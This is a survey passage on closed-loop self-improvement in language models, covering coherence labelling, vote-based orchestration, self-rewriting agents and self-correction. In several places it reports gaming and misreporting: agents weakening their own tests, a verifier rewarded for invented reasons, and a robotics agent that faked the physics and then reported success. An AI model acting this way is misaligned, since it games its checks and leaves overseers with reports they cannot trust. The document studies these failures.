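Outside such domains, Schaul concluded in 2024 that no existing way of training language models met the feedback condition. Predicting the next word gives a well-defined score, but that score doesn't measure what users want. Human preferences are a better target, but they come from outside the system. A reward model trained on past preferences can run inside the system, but it is as open to gaming as other judges.

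As a remedy, Schaul proposes that the agent play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. No single game has to capture everything the observer wants. A "meta-critic" only has to choose games that help overall, and it can do so after the agent has played them for a while. This makes the judging easier, but the meta-critic is still inside the system, so if its criterion for what helps is wrong, playing more games won't correct it.

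One experiment suggests this is a practical problem. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) let agents revise both their strategies and the tests for those strategies. Weaker agents often ruined useful strategies while keeping tests that were easy to pass. Stronger agents were more stable but could still misjudge how well a strategy would work when conditions changed. Requiring the tests to get steadily stricter didn't reliably fix this.

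### Coherence as a source of feedback

A model's judgments also constrain one another, and a closed loop might get its feedback from how well they fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a method on this idea called internal coherence maximization. It labels a set of statements true or false without using any correct labels, by searching for the labelling D that maximises

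U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others, and α sets its weight. Contradictions are violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. Without such rules, the search can end up labelling everything true, which makes every label easy to predict.

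The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement, give it the label that the model predicts from the others, and repair any contradictions.
3. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
4. Repeat, then train the model on the resulting labels.

One claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Each is paired with its opposite, and the rules allow a labelling to accept only one claim from each pair. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can predict the label for the honesty claim from the label for the correct-code claim, so the labelling that accepts these two claims scores well.

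Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on correct labels or, for the choice between replies, on labels from individual people:

| Task | Coherence labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school arithmetic | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
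| Guessing which of two blog authors is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

People guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so on that task the method brought out an ability of the model's that human labels would have hidden.

The same team then used coherence labels to train a reward model, which they used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This is a harder test than labelling, because reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit flaws in a reward. But another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the test could miss any flaws that the two reward models shared.

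*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on moral judgments. A reward model trained on coherence labels reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain where the supervision comes from. They define coherence as the joint probability of a whole set of answers under the model, so the model can describe a coherent set compactly. Searching for coherent answers favours patterns that the model learned in pretraining, and it succeeds to the extent that those patterns match the truth. Their main theorem covers learning with at least some correct labels, and they offer a conjecture for learning with none.

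Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the results. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code on the task of choosing between replies. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, and stopping at the peak would have required correct labels. They also found that the misconceptions test may leak information, because the consistency rules used information about which answers shared the same true label.

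Their simpler methods, such as repeatedly using the model's own predictions as examples in the next prompt, came close to the reported results. This supports the idea that models contain knowledge that is easy to draw out, but it doesn't support the need for such an elaborate search. With more than ten times as many examples, however, training on correct labels gained about ten more points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

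### Where coherence picks out the wrong concept

Truth is only one of many concepts that can organise a set of statements coherently. Wen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which a person prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

A more worrying case is when the model finds a coherent pattern other than the one its designers wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify political statements by factual correctness. With nearly every method they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On arithmetic, adding a note that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Adding extra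 punctuation instead usually changed accuracy by less than five points, which suggests that features interfere more when they are more noticeable to the model.

These tests used a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute, along with methods that read a model's internal activity, so they don't measure exactly how often the original method would fail. But the problem follows from the objective. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same search to infer the values of different personas, on the premise that someone's position on one issue constrains their position on others. A socialist and a libertarian can both have coherent views, so coherence alone can't show which of them is right about a disputed fact.

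Canavan and colleagues found two further weaknesses. Methods that used training examples were poor at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the examples were safe. When the researchers mixed arithmetic with political value judgments, the methods were about as confident about the judgments as about the arithmetic, so their confidence didn't show which questions had a definite answer.

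A closed loop can therefore meet Schaul's feedback condition for the concepts that the model has already learned well and that stand out more than competing ones in the data. But a high score doesn't show that the loop has found the intended concept, because a coherent mistake gets a high score too. Wen and colleagues still expect people to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

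## The case that orchestration makes unreliable models reliable

Computer memory occasionally flips a bit, yet computers run for years without anyone noticing, because engineers store extra bits that computers use to detect and correct the errors. Advocates of orchestration, which arranges many model calls into one system, think engineers can make language models dependable in a similar way. They accept that a single call makes mistakes and often fails to detect them, but claim that the structure around the calls can catch these mistakes, even if every call goes to the same unreliable model.

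### Voting until one answer leads

An ordinary majority vote takes a fixed number of samples. A more efficient method is to keep sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, so easy questions need few samples and questions on which the samples disagree get more.

Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after the wrong one has received n votes, it has n + k votes itself, and that exact sequence of votes has probability pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1−p)ⁿ. Now swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence, which has probability pⁿ(1−p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Whatever n is, the original sequence is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds between the two answers' total chances of winning, and since those chances add up to 1,

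P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, which gives a 36% chance of finishing a million steps without an error. A lead of four raises the chance of finishing without an error to 99% and takes about 4.1 samples per step. Without voting, that chance is effectively zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of six is enough for a 99.9% chance over a billion steps.

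Like a majority vote, this rule lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. With p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of success from 40% to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. This can happen even when a model's average accuracy is high. If a model is right 99% of the time on almost every step of a long task but 40% of the time on one, a lead of three gives the whole task at most a 23% chance of success, and a larger lead reduces that further.

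### Splitting a task into small steps

Voting works only when answers match, and long answers rarely do. A model that gets each move of a puzzle right 99% of the time will write 1,000 correct moves in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. If each call makes a single move, most answers will be correct, and the system can vote on each move.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER on this principle and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading models that had to write out the whole solution solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely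 with more.

MAKER works as follows:

1. A call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format.
3. Further calls answer the same question until one answer leads by three votes.
4. The winning position goes to the next step, whose calls see nothing of the earlier history.

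The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. It made an error on the order of once in a thousand steps. At that rate, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with k = 3, and the system did make every move correctly.

Discarding suspicious answers mattered mainly on steps that were unusually hard for the model. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 votes. In some of the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and placed disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was really disk 2.

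The designers supplied much of what made the task easy to split. Their strategy settled every move in advance: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They also chose the size of a step and the answer format, and wrote a program that rejected any position that didn't contain all 20 disks exactly once. Before the full run, they compared sample answers with the known correct moves to choose the model and the value of k.

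During the run, nothing outside the model checked whether the moves were right. MAKER is therefore good evidence that voting can keep a very long process accurate when the model already tends to get each step right, but not that the model can work out what the steps should be. Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction, between execution and insight.

A first attempt at the harder problem used multiplication. In some calls, the model proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favourable case, though, because it has simple parts and an exact rule for combining them. Nobody has shown that research questions, for example, can be divided this way.

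### Separating the author from the critic

When answers can't be compared by exact match, a system can use one model call to write an answer and another to criticise it. Giving the critic a fresh prompt responds to Tsui's finding that models tend to miss their own errors, and the prompt can tell the critic to look for particular faults.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task about predicting stock returns. One model call built the data for the prediction, and another audited it. The auditor found that the data included returns from after the event, which overlapped with the returns the system was supposed to predict. A coordinating call sent the work back, and the first call removed the overlapping returns. But the first test of the correction was faulty because it counted undefined values as passes.

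*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of how local checks remove errors from a network of agents, and MAKER's structure resembles the kind the paper recommends. The theory doesn't cover debates between models, because their messages can be persuasive but wrong. For example, a critic can talk an author out of a correct answer.

Early results for debate were mixed. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on GPT-3.5. Debate scored 39.0% on multilingual school mathematics, against 28.0% for a single step-by-step attempt, but it did worse than the single attempt on reading comprehension, scoring 60.6 against 64.2.

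### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

People chose the structure in all these cases. A system could instead search for one by rewriting its own scaffold and keeping the changes that work. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would make a change only after proving that it helps, while its successors keep changes that do well in tests.

Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent can read and replace its own code while it is running. They write one update as

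πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

where π is the code that solves tasks, I is the code that makes improvements, r is the latest score and g is the goal. In simpler systems, I never changes. The score comes from problems with known answers, so the check is external.

On the mathematics problems, the agent's final code scored 64.2% with GPT-3.5, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, which uses a fixed procedure to search for new agent designs. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 34.9% and 34.6%, so the extra freedom made little difference. An unrestricted version reached 90.6% on mathematics, mainly by calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. On a number puzzle, one run failed six times to improve its use of the language model, then replaced the model with an ordinary search program and solved every problem.

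The process was unstable. Performance fell temporarily in 92 of 100 attempts on the mathematics problems, and 14 attempts ended worse than they started. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code. Accuracy also depended on feedback from running the code, falling from 64.2% to 49.4% without the mechanism that reports errors to the agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, protects itself from bad rewrites by keeping an archive of earlier agents. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

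1. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

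Keeping weaker agents lets the search recover from a setback. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, scored lower than their parents. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models didn't change, so the gains came from better tools and a better arrangement of model calls.

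Choosing the best of many agents on the same tasks can exaggerate the gain, but part of the gain carried over to other tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement was recursive. In one comparison, the original agent wrote every modification, so the agent making the changes never improved. Progress began well but soon levelled off, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at modifying themselves. However, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that such human-designed procedures will hold agents back as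 their tasks and abilities change.

Later systems change this part of the design. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole lineages of agents are, rather than single agents. Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in several domains to this approach.

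The Darwin Gödel Machine selects by benchmark score, which is an external check. Its results therefore show what a search over scaffolds can achieve with a good external signal, and even that signal can be gamed. But a scaffold found this way may still help where no such signal exists. For example, one feature it discovered makes several attempts at a problem and has another model call pick the best, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

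### Training on self-designed workflows

Lee and colleagues make the clearest claim for recursive improvement by orchestration. In their method, Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, one model designs workflows, carries them out, scores the results and trains on the records. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics that GPT-5.5 had written. One cycle has five steps:

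1. The model writes a workflow, which sets out the role of each helper, its instructions, what it must report back, and the order of the calls.
2. Copies of the model carry out the workflow, producing code, results and a report.
3. The model compares the output with the best so far and explains its preference. It uses this feedback to revise the workflow, and the search continues for a set number of rounds.
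4. The model carries out the best workflow 18 times for each task and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
5. The model trains on the records of the top 15 runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt so that it learns to organise the work without being told how.

The trained model then takes over every role in the next cycle. Lee and colleagues ran two cycles, the first of which used 119 records from eight tasks.

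The model's own comparisons guided the workflow search and determined the training data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged finished work only to measure progress, and their verdicts never entered the main loop. The loop did include some outside information, because the model ran its code and received the errors. People also wrote the rules for collecting the training runs, including an instruction to verify each helper's work before building on it.

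Lee and colleagues compare their method with several other 2026 systems:

| System | What changes | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| RHI | Workflow prompts | Comparisons of finished work |
| TTHE | Scaffold | The same model's judgments, informed by running the code |
| SIA | Scaffold and weights | A separate Claude model and task verifiers |
| HASE | Scaffold and weights | Task rewards |
| HELIX | Scaffold, with data for later training | Verified records |
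| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | Workflows and weights | The model's own comparisons |

The same team reports that multi-agent workflows in RHI, its earlier system, outperform single agents on open-ended research. It says that SIA and HASE change the weights but depend on task verifiers or rewards, and that HELIX prepares training data without a reported training run. By this account, the team's own method is the closest of these to a closed loop that changes both the structure and the model.

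On three tasks kept out of the training data, the outside judges preferred the new model's work to the original's in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Lee and colleagues also ran six public benchmarks, without supplying any workflow:

| Benchmark | Who or what scored it | Original | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Program checking outputs | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
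| DSBench | Hidden correct labels | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| MLR-Bench | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software tests | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The main result is that the score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the first four benchmarks, which cover research and data science. The gain reflects both better scores and shorter outputs. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain there must come from shorter outputs. The ratio also excludes the computation used to search for workflows and to train, so it isn't an equal-budget comparison.

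Scores improved most on the two benchmarks that other models graded, mainly because the final model finished more often. On MLR-Bench, the original model delivered a paper in 31 of 60 attempts and the final one in 50, and a missing paper scored zero. The average score of delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though the final model may have completed harder tasks. Finishing more often makes the model more reliable, but it isn't evidence of better research. On the two software benchmarks, where tests determined the score, performance fell a little.

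The evidence of recursion is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out its own workflows and those designed by the once-trained model. The once-trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons, so training on the tasks had also improved its ability to design workflows. Its agreement with the outside judges rose too, from 73% to 91%, and reached 93% after the second cycle. Designing workflows and judging are the skills that produce the next round of improvement, but two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

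Much of the improvement came from using an existing ability more often. On the research tasks, the original model delegated work to a helper in 1 of 110 runs, the once-trained model in 48 and the twice-trained model in 87. When Lee and colleagues instructed both the original and the once-trained model to organise a team, the once-trained model's win rate fell from 62.4% to 53.5%. Delegation can't directly explain the higher MLR-Bench score, because no model delegated work in those runs.

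One experiment challenges the sceptics' emphasis on the judge. When the original model filled every role, the workflow search found, within 20 rounds on 11 of 12 tasks, a result that the outside judges unanimously preferred to the model's unaided work. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than using it both to judge and to design the workflows. Lee and colleagues conclude that skill at workflow design limited the speed of improvement more than skill at judging did.

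But a single result is a noisy measure of a workflow's quality, so a search that keeps a workflow after one good result can easily keep one that was just lucky. In one case, the model ran the same workflow twice. The first run won all six outside judgments, and the second lost all six after the agent got stuck repeating a command.

Better coordination can also produce a more convincing mistake. In a robotics task, a trained model's simulated robot failed to push an object and operate a lever. The model delegated revision of the simulator to a helper, which replaced the physical motion with code that moved things directly towards the goal. The system then reported success, and its work was preferred to the original model's in five of the six outside judgments.

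## Does revising an answer make it more accurate?

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The more answers the model gets right at first, the more revision can make wrong.

### Two rates and the limit they set

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe revision with two rates. CL, the "confidence level", is the chance that a right answer is still right after a round of revision. CS, the "critique score", is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If Accₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

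Accₜ₊₁ = Accₜ · CL + (1 − Accₜ) · CS

The first term counts the right answers that survive the round, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a value A for which A = A · CL + (1 − A) · CS. Solving for A gives

A = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance from A by CL − CS.

Suppose that in each round of revision a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then approaches 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, then to about 69%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%, then to about 86%. Out of 1,000 questions, its first round changes 45 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones and fixes only 20 of its 100 mistakes.

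Revision therefore helps only while

CS / (1 − CL) > Acc / (1 − Acc)

If a model's first answers are 60% accurate, revision raises accuracy only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19. A model that gets better at revising can still gain less from it if its first answers have improved faster.

A perfect verifier would stop the model from changing right answers, so CL would be 1 and the limit would be 100% for any CS above zero.

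Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and eight sets of questions. They asked each question again for five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer. With the two rates estimated from a single round, the formula closely predicted the results of later rounds. But a loop like Self-Refine keeps earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt, so its rates could change between rounds.

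The rates may also not be constant, because some mistakes are harder to fix than others. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Of its 400 mistakes, 100 are slips that it fixes 80% of the time, and 300 are misunderstandings that it never detects. In the first round it fixes 80 of the 400 mistakes, so CS is 20% and the formula predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. In the second round it fixes only 16 of the remaining 320, so CS drops to 5%. Accuracy never passes 70%, because the 300 misunderstandings remain.

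Yang and colleagues report that models with a perfect verifier approached 100% accuracy. But several of their question sets offer only a few possible answers, so a model that keeps guessing will eventually choose the right one.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known evidence against self-correction comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer and report any problems, then answer again using the review. The model did this at most twice, with no outside information.

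On 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. To stay at 95.5%, the model would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones.

When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5% instead. GPT-4 started with nine wrong answers out of 200 and corrected four of them within two rounds. Without the answer key, it couldn't identify which answers to leave unchanged.

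The loss of accuracy varied widely with the task and the wording of the review instruction. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different one. On arithmetic, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one review instruction but only to 58.0% with another. CL and CS therefore depend on the model, the task and the prompt, so a developer can't measure them once and reuse them everywhere.

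Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's reported gains to a weak first prompt. The task was to write text that met certain constraints, and the instructions for giving feedback described those constraints more fully than the instructions for the first draft did. In the original experiment, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

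Self-Refine did better on tasks where quality was a matter of preference. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) notes that Self-Refine's original gains were large on tasks such as writing dialogue replies and modest on reasoning.

### Tasks on which revision helps

Newer models often gain from revision, particularly on answers that are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers, again without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Other tasks came from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

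Their counts of fixed and spoiled answers are enough to calculate both rates, and the limit that accuracy would approach if the rates stayed constant:

| Model and task | First answer | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers fixed (CS) | After one revision | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 100% | 74% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 94% | 50% | 65.0% | 89% |
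| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 97% | 25% | 85.1% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 62% | 20% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 23% | 12% | 13.5% | 14% |

On SAT problems, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. The model can check a solution just by going through the clauses one by one. This takes computation but no knowledge beyond the question itself, so the information-theoretic limit on closed loops doesn't rule out this improvement.

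A higher score after revision isn't always a sign of skill. In the last row, Haiku lost more than three quarters of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, but its score still rose because it had few right answers at first. A model that gets 89% of multiple-choice questions wrong can raise its score just by choosing again.

Stav and colleagues also asked two other models to rate how checkable the answers were in each type of BBEH puzzle. Revision tended to help more on types with more checkable answers (correlation 0.65). It helped little or not at all on types that scored low for both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending films. In Codenames, a word-clue game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, although the other four models improved.

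These comparisons set a single answer against a revised answer that took two or three calls, so they don't show that revision beats a majority vote using the same number of calls. The gains were also small for Gemini 3 Pro outside SAT. Reasoning models already check and revise their work before giving a first answer, which may leave less for a further round to correct. That would fit *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), in which explicit criticism helped weaker models most. The models in that test, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds while making few correct answers wrong.

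### Finding a fault and fixing it

Most work isn't as easy to check as a logic puzzle. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

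In one condition, the model could revise its answer up to four times and chose for itself when to stop. In the other, it learned after each attempt which checklist items it had missed. The figures are the percentage of answers that passed:

| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
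| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Except for the smallest models, then, the main obstacle was knowing what to fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the full checklist but no verdict on its answer. When the researchers revealed only half of the missed items, models fixed those but mostly failed to find the others. A checklist contains information about what the examiner wants that the question alone may not reveal, so some of this difficulty isn't a failure of self-criticism.

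The guided scores somewhat overstate how well the models revise, because the feedback comes from the same checklist used to grade the answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution. The strict pass mark has the opposite effect, because it gives no credit for a revision that improves an answer without making it complete. Some subjects were also exceptions to the overall pattern. In law, without guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

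One reason unguided revision does so little may be that models reason less once they have an answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after its first answer. On the first attempt, it often questioned its own steps and tried other approaches, but in later rounds it mostly confirmed that the existing answer was consistent.

Even a clear explanation of a mistake doesn't guarantee that a model will correct it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models near-ideal feedback. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

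The experimenters did not have the models revise correct answers, so CL was 1 and the formula predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. Instead, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

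Jiang and colleagues then used another model to sort, by cause, the errors that Claude 3.7 had failed to correct on four of the tests. Depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, 62.8% to 100% of these errors remained because it failed to act on clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from poor feedback. The sorting model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

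This happens when some mistakes are much harder to correct than others, as in the example of slips and misunderstandings. Different models got stuck on different questions, and neither a model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained which ones. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those the model had already tried raised accuracy but didn't eliminate the gap.

Later models may use feedback better. In *CCTU* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools under complicated constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors when it received detailed feedback, compared with 19% for OpenAI's older o3. Small models still use feedback poorly. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models of up to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to questions they had missed and asked them to write hints for themselves. The hints raised accuracy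 by only 4.4 points on average.

### Proofs that a model checks in words

Some of the best results for self-refinement come from long mathematical proofs in ordinary language, even though the results so far suggest that self-checking should fail on them. One subtle gap can invalidate several pages of such a proof, and no program can check the text directly.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a model that judged itself badly. When they asked it to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They taught it to judge better in four steps:

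1. Mathematicians marked a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model learned to predict the marks.
2. The verifier could still earn a full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark for an invented reason. Mathematicians therefore marked its criticisms too, and a second judge learned from those marks to tell whether the faults were real.
3. A generator learned to write proofs and to assess them, with the verifier and the second judge supplying the reward.
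4. The verifier trained on the generator's newer, harder proofs, and the cycle repeated. In the last two rounds, many automatic checks of each proof replaced the mathematicians' marks.

The generator's reward depended 76% on the quality of its proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. It earned nothing for a worthless proof that it claimed was perfect, but 0.24 if it correctly described what was wrong with the same proof. Overstating a proof's quality therefore lowered the reward, and the best strategy was to find and repair as many faults as possible before finishing.

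On the hardest problems, the final model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs in response to the criticisms until one passes all 64 checks or it has done 16 rounds. If a single check misses a certain flaw 90% of the time and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the model can't recognise the flaw at all, all 64 checks will miss it.

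Human experts marked the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. On the Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed the 64 checks. When a proof fell short, the model could usually identify what was wrong with it.

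DeepSeekMath-V2's results are strong evidence that a model can check its own long arguments. The model gets no outside feedback while it revises, but it learned to judge arguments by training on mathematicians' grades. It also trained mostly on olympiad problems, much like those in the test. The results therefore show that outside judgment can carry over to new problems of a familiar kind, but not that a model can do without it.

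Google DeepMind obtained similar results with Aletheia, a system that Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. One model, Gemini Deep Think, generates, verifies and revises solutions until it approves one as verifier or the system reaches a limit. The team found that when the model saw a finished solution without the reasoning that had produced it, it recognised flaws it had previously overlooked. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. This fits Tsui's finding that models more readily correct mistakes that don't appear to be their own.

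Without using any tools, Aletheia scored higher on a set of 30 olympiad-level problems than Deep Think alone did with similar or more computation, though Feng and colleagues couldn't control Aletheia's computation exactly. Many self-refinement methods fail this kind of comparison. The gain isn't limited to Google's system. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes another verify-and-refine procedure that solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems with general-purpose models, far more than the same models solved without it.

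### When the problems are open

Research problems separate the system's own approval from correctness much more sharply. In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind and several universities ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed them over several decades. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened when people graded the solutions that Aletheia's verifier had passed:

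| Problems | Solutions the system approved | Verdict of human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad level | 29 of 30 | 96% average score |
| PhD-level exercises | Fewer than 60% | More than 82% correct |
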